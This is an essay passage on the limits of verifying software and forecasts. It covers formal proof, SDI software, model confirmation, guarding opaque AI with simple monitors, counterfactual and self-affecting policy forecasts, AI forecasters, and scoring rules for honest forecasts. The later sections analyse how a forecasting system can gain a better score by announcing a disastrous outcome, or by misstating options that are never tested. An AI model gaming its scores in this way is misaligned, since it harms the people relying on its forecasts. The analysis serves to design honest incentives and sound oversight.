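A proof can cover every case, including those that tests leave out. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. For example, a program that assigns patients to beds might have the specification that no bed ever holds two patients. At the start every bed is empty, so the property holds. The programmer then proves that each operation (admitting, moving or discharging a patient) preserves the property. The property therefore holds after any sequence of operations,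 however long. The number of paths through the program matters little, because the proof deals with each operation once instead of listing the paths.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith explained that what people call a proof of correctness establishes only that two descriptions agree, the program and its specification. A program acts on the world through a model that represents some things and leaves out others. The specification uses the same model, so the proof cannot establish that the model fits the world. Smith's example was the American radar system that mistook the rising moon for a missile attack in 1960. A program can make that mistake and still meet its specification if nobody thought to include the moon.

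In the hospital program, a "bed" is a record in a database. If a ward has closed six beds for lack of nurses without reporting it, the program may assign patients to them, and the theorem will still be true. The gap between what can be proved and what happens in the hospital is wider for a policy forecast. A proof could show whether the program subtracts postponed patients once or twice, but not whether some of them return as emergencies, since that depends on the patients.

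Proofs can also contain mistakes. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that although the tools have improved, nobody collects figures on how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false. Even a modest rate of error would matter a great deal, as Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows with an invented case. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in ten million per flight, but that the other 10 per cent turn out far worse, at one in a hundred. A passenger who can't tell them apart accepts a risk of up to

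0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or one in a thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the models whose safety analysis was wrong, so making the analysis of the good models ten times stricter would hardly help. A more modest second argument would help more. If the designers can also show that the risk is no worse than one in 10,000 even when the main analysis is wrong, the total falls to about one in 100,000. After that, a growing record of flights without surprises can justify more confidence.

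### Software for a war nobody could rehearse

In March 1983, President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software that could track incoming warheads, tell them apart from decoys and direct weapons at them. The computer scientist David Parnas, who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, served on a panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust such software.

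*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), a collection of essays, begins with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. When the load on a bridge changes slightly, the bridge's response also changes slightly, so an engineer who has tested two loads knows a good deal about the loads in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states and no such continuity, so success on one input is weak evidence that it will work on even a very similar one.

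Armed forces test software under realistic conditions and then repair it in use. Parnas describes programmers travelling to navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes written on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. The builders of a missile defence could do neither, because nobody could stage a full nuclear attack beforehand and the real one would be over before anyone could repair the program. The enemy would also choose the decoys and could change them on the day.

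John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, soon objected that no principle of computer science rules out writing and debugging a program for any particular task (McCarthy (1985), in *Statement on SDI for RISKS*, repeats the remark). This is a fair reply to the claim that such software cannot exist, which Parnas sometimes comes close to making. But his main argument, in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986), is that people will never trust the software because they cannot verify it by actual use. Even if the program were perfect, its owners would have no good reason to think so.

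The other reply was that simulation could replace real battles. The New York Times (1985) reported this as the view of the programme's Commander Offutt, and McCarthy (1985) argued in a letter that a simulated battle could put more stress on the software than a real attack. McCarthy was right about the kinds of stress that a tester can increase, such as the number of warheads. But simulated decoys behave as the simulator's designers imagined, and Parnas worried about decoys that nobody had imagined. A simulation can therefore show that the system fails, but it gives much weaker evidence that the system will work.

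The argument went on for years. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, found a significant probability that software problems would make the defence fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed the finding.

The strength of Parnas's argument depends on what the defence was for. If it was meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete, so that the country could stop relying on deterrence, it had to work almost perfectly the first time, and his case is very strong. A defence that only had to make an attacker less sure of success could fail fairly often and still be useful, so its owners would need less evidence that it worked.

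### Models of open systems

Parnas's enemy could change the conditions on purpose, but they also change naturally. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Verification is possible only for a closed system, such as a piece of arithmetic, where the premises include everything that affects the result. Natural systems are open. For example, someone who models groundwater has measurements from a few boreholes and has to estimate the properties of the rock between them. Something outside the model, such as a new well, may also change the flow.

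A good match with observations does not prove a model true, because a false model can match them too. Several different models may fit the same data, and errors within one model may cancel, as the cloud and sea-ice errors did in the earlier example. Oreskes and her co-authors conclude that scientists can at most confirm such a model, which means finding evidence that supports it without proving it. Each successful prediction adds some support, and varied successes add more.

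The difference between proving a prediction and having evidence for it matters in practice, because a contractor who calls a groundwater model "verified" encourages a regulator to stop asking how much evidence supports it. Proof may seem like an impossible standard, since nobody has proved even that the sun will rise tomorrow. But the evidence for the sunrise is overwhelming, while the evidence for a model of waste seeping from a site over ten thousand years may be slight.

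### Reasons for trust besides a track record

*Grounds for trust*, by Durán and Formanek, develops computational reliabilism, the view that appealed to Doboszewski and Elder. This view adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine has just made a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

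Goldman does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want scientists to have reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources of such reasons:

1. Verification and validation, in a weaker sense than Oreskes's: checks that the program solves its equations accurately and that its results match measurements.
2. Robustness analysis, which looks for results that stay the same across differently built models. In their example, two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though one put the share of people affected 5 to 10 per cent higher.
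3. The history of the techniques that went into the program, including their failures.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

This evidence is probably the best answer to anyone who thinks an opaque system can't be trusted, because much of it can exist before the system has made any forecasts. It works less well for new kinds of forecast. For example, a government might take an epidemic model that has done well for several winters and use it to estimate how many lives would be saved by moving everyone over 70 into hotels until spring.

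The checks on the equations still fully apply, because the program solves them equally well for hotels. Past winters provide a test of how fast the virus spreads within a household, but not of how many people would refuse to go to a hotel or how often staff would carry the virus between hotels. If two models both assume that everybody goes, their agreement is not evidence that everybody will. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a technique with a good record in one field may be unreliable in another.

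The case for trusting a model therefore depends mostly on expert judgment. Durán and Formanek accept that this already happens in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. But experts also choose the model's assumptions and decide which results look reasonable, so their approval is not a separate check.

A process is reliable if it is usually right within some class of cases, so a claim of reliability also depends on which class is chosen. The model may be right about nine winters in ten, but nobody knows how often it is right about hotels, and a critic will deny that success with winters is much evidence about hotels. Littlewood and Strigini met the same problem in engineering when they asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building computerised flight controls, and found that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity. Computational reliabilism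 can support the familiar parts of a new forecast, but the unfamiliar parts require new evidence, which could be collected, for instance, by asking a few hundred people over 70 whether they would go.

### Guarding opaque parts with simple ones

Engineers who build dangerous machinery often reduce their reliance on an opaque component by adding a simpler one that checks what it does and steps in if it goes beyond a safe limit. A nuclear reactor, for example, has an emergency shutdown system separate from its ordinary controls. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection.

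If a controller and its guard fail independently, testing them separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole system. Suppose an opaque controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands, and the guard misses one in 10,000 of those errors. A dangerous error then gets through once in ten million demands. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 30 million failure-free trials, but testing the parts separately takes only about 3,000 for the controller and 30,000 for the guard. The calculation is wrong if both parts tend to fail on the same cases, as they may if they share a sensor. Separately written versions of one program can also fail on the same cases.

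A guard also has to be simple enough for people to understand completely, since otherwise they would have a second opaque system. Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that formal proof will be tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it, and that reliability analysis needs a system with few interacting parts.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks, and that the traditional remedy, a near-complete understanding of the design, is currently infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards. They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to make the AI itself deserve confidence through careful training and testing. Some researchers hope to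 produce AI systems with guaranteed safety, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider these proposals speculative.

Good guards are hard to build when they have to perceive the world. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles must first detect those vehicles, which usually takes machine learning as well. One proposed solution is to use several layers, in which simpler or different systems guard the first guard, ending with one that engineers can build and check by conventional methods.

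A policy forecast is even harder to guard. A hospital-planning system could have a guard that rejects any plan leaving a region with fewer than 50 free emergency beds. Anyone can understand that rule and check a plan against it by counting beds. But no simple rule can determine whether postponing surgery will save lives. A guard that could determine this would have to make its own forecast, which somebody would then have to check. Lem's advisers likewise had no rule that would have picked out the two medicines.

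A simple guard can still limit the harm from a wrong forecast. It might confine every new policy to one region for its first year, or forbid any policy that the government could not reverse within a month. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that recovery is not a suitable strategy where a failure would be irreversible. For such systems, they suggest watching for near misses so that people can impose controls before the system reaches a critical stage.

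## Why a forecast about a policy is harder to check than one about the weather

Nobody follows every step of a modern weather model either, but people can still check its forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the probability she gave was about right. She finds out each day whether it rained, and her forecasts don't affect the rain. She also makes no claim about what the weather would have been if somebody had acted differently.

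A policy forecast lacks all of these advantages. Part of it is about something that will never happen, the rest may take decades to check, and people may change their behaviour because of the policy or even the forecast itself.

### The outcome nobody sees

Nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome, and the statistician Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. To get around it, people compare towns that have a policy with towns that don't, but the comparison can be badly misleading if the towns differed from the start.

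Suppose an infection spreads through 100 towns of equal size, and the government can send extra nurses who prevent a fifth of the deaths.

| | Towns | Deaths per town without nurses | Deaths per town with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly hit | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Mildly hit | 80 | 10 | 8 |

The government sends the nurses to the 20 badly hit towns. The records then show 40 deaths in each town with nurses and 10 in each town without them, so the nurses seem to have quadrupled the deaths.

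A program fitted to these records will forecast 40 deaths for a town with nurses and 10 for a town without. Both forecasts will be right every month as long as officials keep sending nurses to the worst towns, so the program will build an excellent track record. It fails only when somebody uses it to make a decision. If the government withdraws the nurses because of the forecast, deaths in the badly hit towns will rise to 50 instead of falling to 10.

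A statistician cannot compare equally badly hit towns with and without nurses, because every badly hit town got nurses. Even if a few had gone without, officials might have passed them over for a reason nobody recorded.

A randomised trial solves the problem by taking the choice away from officials. If the government draws lots within each group, 10 badly hit and 40 mildly hit towns get nurses, and the same number of each go without. The towns with nurses then average 14.4 deaths and the others 18, which correctly shows a reduction of a fifth. A government that plans to help every town eventually can draw lots for the order instead, and use the towns still waiting to estimate what would have happened without nurses.

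Trials can also justify relying on something nobody fully understands, such as certain drugs. In *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018) suggest building similar evidence for AI in public services, but add that a "proven" measure may fail in a new setting for unknown reasons.

Many policies do not allow such a trial. A central bank cannot set different interest rates for randomly chosen towns, and a country has only one border policy at a time. Even where a trial is possible, if infected people travel, nurses in one town also save lives in the next, so the towns without nurses no longer show what would have happened without the programme. Results from a small trial may also not hold for a national programme, because ten towns can hire nurses from elsewhere, while a national programme has to take them from other wards.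 A staged trial ends when the last town gets its nurses, so it cannot measure effects that take longer than that to appear.

Without a trial, a government can compare the country with its own past or with a similar country. Holland recognised that such comparisons can be reasonable, but they depend on assuming that the two cases would have turned out alike without the policy. The government cannot confirm this from data for the period when the policy is in force.

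### When people change with the policy

People often change their behaviour in response to government policy, but the air doesn't. The economist Robert Lucas objected to the forecasting models of his day on these grounds in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). The models consisted of equations fitted to past behaviour. That behaviour depended partly on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change the relationships that economists were using to forecast its effects.

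Inflation and unemployment are the best-known case. Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and half a point lower for each point of unexpected inflation, because firms that are surprised by high prices hire more workers:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy, people expect 2 per cent inflation for many years, while actual inflation varies between 0 and 4 per cent. An economist who knows nothing about expectations finds that unemployment was 7 per cent when inflation was 0 per cent, and 5 per cent when inflation was 4 per cent. She concludes that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, which fits all the past data. The government asks what would happen if it kept inflation at 6 per cent, and she forecasts unemployment of 4 per cent.

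In the first year, people still expect 2 per cent inflation, and unemployment falls to 4 per cent, as forecast. But they soon come to expect 6 per cent inflation, and unemployment returns to 6 per cent. A check after one year would therefore increase confidence in a model that fails once people adapt to the policy.

Economists responded by trying to model what people want and how they form expectations, since these may stay the same when policy changes. This is an improvement if they get the expectations right, but the old data may provide little evidence of how people will form them under a policy they have never experienced. The objection is also weaker for some policies than for others. If a government changes a tax slightly and few people notice, the old relationship may hold well enough.

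### Too many combinations to try

Policies also affect one another. A housing subsidy may have a different effect where builders can get planning permission than where they can't. If a country has 100 measures in force, there are 4,950 pairs of measures that might interact and 161,700 triples. Testing every pair, at one a year, would take nearly five thousand years, and the law would change during that time. Adding one more measure creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples.

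Researchers can test many pairs at once. If they assign ten measures to towns by separate lotteries, about a quarter of the towns will have any given pair, and the same towns provide evidence on all 45 pairs. But estimating how much two measures change each other's effect takes about four times as many towns as estimating an effect of the same size from one measure. Testing many pairs also produces false findings. If none of the 4,950 pairs interacted, a test with the usual 5 per cent error rate would still flag about 248 of them.

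Most pairs of measures probably interact very little, and knowing how the measures work can narrow the search, though nobody knew how Lem's two medicines worked. The weather also has many interacting parts, but the same physics governs them every day, so forecasters can use each day's weather to test many of the interactions that will matter tomorrow. But a new law can create a combination that has never existed anywhere.

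### Answers that take decades

Even when a forecast about a policy can be checked, the answer may come too late to be useful. A pension reform or a dam may have its main effects 30 years from now, and researchers have few scored forecasts over such periods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. This can be checked against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, but many old forecasts are too imprecise to judge. Open Philanthropy adds that agencies may no longer reliably measure the forecast quantity by the forecast date.

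The best evidence on forecasts spanning decades comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people in the first round and 34 in the second estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The second group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects like these to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

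They graded each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 for the others.

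In a later commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same researchers measured how well forecasters distinguished countries that would change from those that would not. Given one country that became a nuclear power and one that did not, the chance that specialists had assigned the first a higher probability was 98 per cent for forecasts over 5 years and 97 per cent over 25. For the other forecasters it fell from 93 to 89 per cent, and on borders it fell from 86 to 75 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

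This is good evidence against the view that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead, but there is very little of it. Only five of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons over 25 years had positive answers, and those five came from just three events, the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea were each counted twice because both rounds asked about them.

The scores also depend on which of several possible histories took place. In 1997, specialists' estimates of the chance of nuclear war within ten years averaged 5 per cent, and the others' averaged 13 per cent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come by 2007, they would have scored worse with the same forecasts. This luck averages out over a year of daily rain forecasts, but forecasts about a quarter of a century can be scored against only one history.

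These people were also forecasting events rather than the effects of policies, so the 25-year record doesn't test whether they could predict those effects. The commentary takes up an objection by the political scientist Paul Poast that policy-makers care less about a 30 per cent chance of Iran becoming a nuclear power than about how that chance would change if the United States eased or tightened its sanctions.

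### What AI forecasters have shown

Language models that search for information and produce probabilities have recently become much better at forecasting. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus still found professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish the performance of the best AI systems from that of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September. Other AIs came second and fifth.

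Forecasters disagree about how close AI is to human performance. Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares today's AI with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The Institute plans a new human round this autumn. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches. But he also thinks AI is now close to human performance, and the remaining gap, if there is one, seems small.

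For policy, the kind of question an AI was tested on matters more than its ranking. The Cup's questions had to be settled by September. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the AI receives the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an online analysis of the results up to August, found that no entrant had reliably beaten that price. On those questions, an AI can do well by staying close to the market price, but a finance ministry asking about a reform of pensions in 2056 will usually have no such price to give it.

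An AI's success at short-range forecasts is still some evidence about its long-range ones, because any forecast requires it to read widely, use past frequencies sensibly and handle probabilities correctly. In Tetlock's data, accuracy also lasted longest on the subject where specialists already had an advantage in short-range forecasts.

Errors that are hard to detect in three-month forecasts can change decisions that depend on thirty-year ones. Suppose one system puts the chance that a pension fund collapses at 0.1 per cent a month, and another puts it at 0.3 per cent. Over three months, they forecast about 0.3 and 0.9 per cent, and it would take something like a thousand independent questions of this kind to tell which was right. If the monthly risks stay constant, the thirty-year forecasts are 30 and 66 per cent. A minister might well approve the scheme if the risk were 30 per cent but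 reject it at 66.

The monthly risk may not stay constant either. Over a season, the laws, technology and main political parties mostly stay the same, and a forecaster can do well by assuming they will. Over thirty years that assumption is much less safe, and few of today's scores measure how well a system does without it. Developers can also improve a system after every round of three-month questions, and they can run 120 such rounds in the time it takes to settle one thirty-year question.

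People checking a policy forecast could try to shorten the wait for results by asking an AI about the past as if it were the future. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such tests are prone to leaks, in which the system has information from after the question's date. A thirty-year test would need a system that had learned nothing written since 1996. The test would also cover only one stretch of history, so its thousands of questions would be far from independent.

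Human forecasters have the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts, 169 people in all, who in 2022 had made forecasts about long-term dangers to humanity. The two groups did equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so their short-range scores are no reason to prefer one group where they disagree about the rest of the century.

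The evidence that AI can forecast well also comes mainly from questions about what will happen, not about what a policy would change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a test by the Institute about a year earlier found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens. The experts interviewed for the piece thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

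Even a good answer to a conditional question may not tell a government what to do. The program fitted to the 100 towns correctly answered the conditional question "If a town gets extra nurses, how many people will die there?" every month. But governments are already buying such forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting firm, has worked for the British government.

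### Forecasts that change the outcome

A weather forecast does not make rain more likely, but a bank's forecast that a borrower will default can make default more likely, because the bank then charges a higher interest rate, which is harder to pay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the loan example to introduce predictions that influence the outcome they are about, which it calls performative. A plainer name is self-affecting forecasts.

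Suppose a newspaper publishes an estimate of the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the published figure is below 50 per cent, most depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 10 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or higher, many hurry to the bank and the true chance is 90 per cent.

A forecast of 10 per cent is then accurate, and so is a forecast of 90 per cent. If the newspaper published 10 per cent for 100 such banks, about 10 would suffer a run, and if it published 90 per cent, about 90 would. Its figures would match events equally well in both cases. The Brier score cannot separate them either. When a forecast p is accurate, its average score is

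p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

which is 0.09 for both 10 and 90 per cent. The formula contains the forecast and the frequency of runs, but nothing about the depositors' savings. A system graded only on accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps 80 more banks open.

A forecaster can even score better by making the worse outcome more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose depositors react more gradually to forecasts of a run, so that forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all accurate. Under their formula, announcing that a run is certain raises its true chance to 94.6 per cent, for an average score of 0.054. The announcement is slightly false and disastrous for the bank, but it scores better than any accurate forecast because it makes the outcome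 more predictable. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, a forecast strictly between 0 and 100 per cent that gets the best score is almost never accurate.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests that competition could produce forecasting systems that make events more predictable, without anyone designing them to do so. If customers buy forecasts from the firm with the best record, a firm whose forecasts happen to have this effect will gain customers, even if nobody there knows why its record is so good.

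A system that does not account for its own influence can still settle on the bad outcome. Developers usually respond to errors by retraining a model on newer data. If the newspaper's model starts at 40 per cent, runs follow 10 per cent of the time, so retraining moves its forecast to 10 per cent, where it stays. If it starts at 55 per cent, it ends at 90 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that retraining no longer changes performatively stable. New data cannot show the developers that anything is wrong, because they match the forecast. A stable model may not even be accurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods designed to find a stable model arrive at the one with the largest average error.

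If the effects are reversed, a published figure below 50 per cent makes everyone careless, and the true chance of a run is 90 per cent. If the newspaper publishes 50 per cent or more, the central bank steps in and the true chance is 10 per cent. No published forecast is accurate, and retraining makes the forecast jump back and forth between 10 and 90 per cent forever.

This depends on the sudden change at 50 per cent. If the central bank did a little more for every rise in the published figure, so that the true chance fell smoothly from 90 to 10 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent would be accurate. But governments often have to choose between acting and not acting. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of Covid-19 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The government imposes social distancing only if many cases are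 forecast, so a forecast of many cases leads to few, and a forecast of few leads to many.

When people can act on a forecast and change the outcome, a wrong forecast may have been the most useful one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that if a warning prompts action that stops an epidemic, the forecast may look mistaken in hindsight. An official who judged forecasters only by comparing their figures with the number of cases would dismiss the forecaster whose warning had saved lives.

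Boeken and colleagues show that forecasters can avoid the contradiction by making a separate forecast for each action. For example, a forecaster might predict many cases without distancing and few with it. If the government then imposes distancing and there are few cases, both forecasts can be correct. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's action. If people also stay at home because the forecast frightened them, publishing it still changes the outcome.

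If the forecast is split into one with distancing and one without, only the forecast for the policy the government chooses can be checked. A government that orders distancing and sees few cases can't observe whether there would have been many without it. A forecaster who exaggerated the number of cases without distancing, to make sure the government ordered it, would therefore get the same score as one who told the truth, unless the government used a scoring rule designed to prevent this.

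## Rewarding honest forecasts about options not taken

Governments can pay forecasters, or choose between them, using a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome. Good scoring rules for weather forecasts date from the 1950s. But when a government uses a forecast to decide what to do, forecasters can sometimes score better under the same rules by lying about the option it rejects, and each way of removing that incentive has a drawback.

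### A score that rewards honesty

Suppose an expert believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent, and her client pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she reports a probability r of rain, her expected payment is proportional to 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This rises with r, so she expects to earn the most by claiming to be certain of rain.

The logarithmic score avoids this. It is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. If she believes the chance is p and reports r, her expected score is

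p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

which is highest when r = p. With a belief of 70 per cent, she expects −0.61 if she reports it honestly, −0.76 if she reports 90 per cent and −0.69 if she reports 50.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The stricter condition matters because a rule that gives everybody zero is also proper, as Chen and Kash (2011) point out in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, but anyone who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens, as Frongillo and Kash (2012) note in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*.

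### When the forecast decides

Now suppose a ministry has to choose between two programmes, A and B. The expert believes that A has a 0.5 chance of succeeding and B has a 0.1 chance. The ministry picks whichever programme she reports as more likely to succeed, then grades her forecast for that programme by the logarithmic score.

If she is honest, the ministry picks A, and her expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69

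If she reports 0.05 for A and is honest about B, the ministry picks B, and her expected score is

0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.33

The forecaster does better by lying about A, but the chance of success falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Nobody will catch the lie, because the ministry never tries A. She needs no reason to prefer B except that its almost certain failure is easier to forecast than a coin toss.

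Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They considered a single expert who cares only about her score and knows how the ministry will choose. The ministry chooses without randomness and sees only the outcome of the option it picks. Under these conditions no scoring rule is strictly proper, because lying about a rejected option doesn't lower the expert's score if the choice stays the same.

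As Hudson explains, Othman and Sandholm showed that a symmetric score makes it impossible for a ministry even to pick the best option and get an honest forecast for that one. A symmetric score, such as the logarithmic score, treats all outcomes alike.

Honest forecasts can be rewarded if success scores higher than failure. One such rule gives 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure, where r is the reported chance of success for the chosen option. If the true chance is p, the expected score is 2pr − r², which is highest at r = p, where it equals p². In the example, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25, while steering the ministry to B has an expected score of at most 0.01.

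To use this rule, however, the ministry has to define success in advance. Chen and Kash extend it to more than two outcomes, but then the ministry must give each outcome a number for how good it is. If a policy saves lives, closes schools and adds to the national debt, the ministry would have to measure all three effects on a single scale.

### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash show that a strictly proper rule exists if the ministry always gives every option some chance of being chosen. In the simplest version, the ministry divides the expert's score by the probability it had given the chosen option.

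Let q be the probability that it chooses A, and let s(A) and s(B) be the scores the expert would expect if the ministry tried A or B. Her overall expected score is then

q × s(A)/q + (1 − q) × s(B)/(1 − q) = s(A) + s(B)

The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by influencing the choice. On average, the ministry grades her as if it had tried both programmes. If it picks the programme with the higher reported chance 99 per cent of the time and the other programme 1 per cent, an honest forecast now scores −1.02 and the lie about A scores −1.85.

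The average success rate falls only from 50 to 49.6 per cent. But the scoring rule multiplies the expert's score by 100 for an option that the ministry picks 1 per cent of the time. About once in 1,000 decisions, the ministry will try B and B will succeed, and an honest expert will score 100 × ln 0.1, or −230. At £1,000 a point, she would owe £230,000 for a good forecast. Chen and Kash assume that experts care only about their average score, but many people would refuse such a contract.

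The ministry also has to go through with whatever the draw selects. Suppose B means letting an epidemic run unchecked. If the draw selected B, as it would one time in a hundred, a minister would be under great pressure to draw again, and an expert who expected that would have little reason to be honest about B. Hudson adds that the formula requires decision makers to know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and they may not.

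### Experts with something to gain

Many experts care about more than their score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

Boutilier's solution is to deduct the forecaster's gain from his pay. If renting the hall is worth £500 to him, the mayor pays him by a proper scoring rule but deducts £500 whenever she rents it. The deduction cancels his gain, so only the score is left to influence him.

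He may not accept these terms, since he might do better by keeping quiet and hoping that the mayor rents the hall anyway. To be sure he cooperates, the mayor may have to offer him the full value of his stake. The mayor can afford that for a banquet, but it may be too expensive when a defence contractor is forecasting how well its own missile shield would work. It is cheaper to find an expert whose interests already match the mayor's, or who has little at stake.

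The mayor must also know what the forecaster stands to gain. Boutilier shows that if she knows this only to within £100, he can gain at most £200 by lying. He is most tempted to lie when the forecast is close to the point at which she would change venue, which is also where a wrong choice harms her least.

In this example, the mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, but a ministry never learns how a programme it rejected would have turned out. Policy forecasts would therefore need another fix as well as the deduction.

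### Asking only for a recommendation

*Minimum-regret contracts for principal-expert problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) develops another approach, which doesn't require forecasts for every option. In Hudson's summary, the expert chooses the option and receives a share of the resulting benefit. She would earn her share half the time with A and a tenth of the time with B, so she recommends A, and the ministry never has to try B.

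The ministry has to measure the benefit as a single number, as it does under the rule that favours success. Hudson warns that the scheme can also fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values, or the ability to report it honestly. The ministry also learns less. It finds out that A is the better programme, but not that A will fail half the time, which it would want to know before cancelling its other plans.

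### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own method keeps the full forecasts and a symmetric score but requires at least two forecasters. Each forecasts every option. The ministry uses the more favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that then looks best. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives her own score minus the other's, or minus the average of the others' if there are more than two forecasters. These differences always add up to zero, so Hudson calls the competition zero-sum.

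Steering the ministry towards a predictable option no longer helps a forecaster, because it raises both scores equally. Suppose both forecasters know the true chances, 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. If both are honest, the ministry picks A and each can expect a score of zero. If one reports 0.05 for A, the ministry still picks A because of the other's 0.5, and the one who lied can expect to finish 0.83 behind.

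If both forecasters report 0.05 for A, the ministry picks B and they tie. But if either one switched to the truth about A, the ministry would pick A and she would finish 0.83 ahead on average. Exaggerating B doesn't work either, because a forecaster who reports 0.6 for B gets the ministry to choose it but can expect to finish 0.55 behind an honest rival.

Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only her own reports, the ministry picks the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this. Forecasts for rejected options may still be wrong. If the ministry wants honest forecasts for some of those too, it can choose at random among the options it is willing to try. Unlike Chen and Kash's method, this lets the ministry exclude a catastrophic option entirely.

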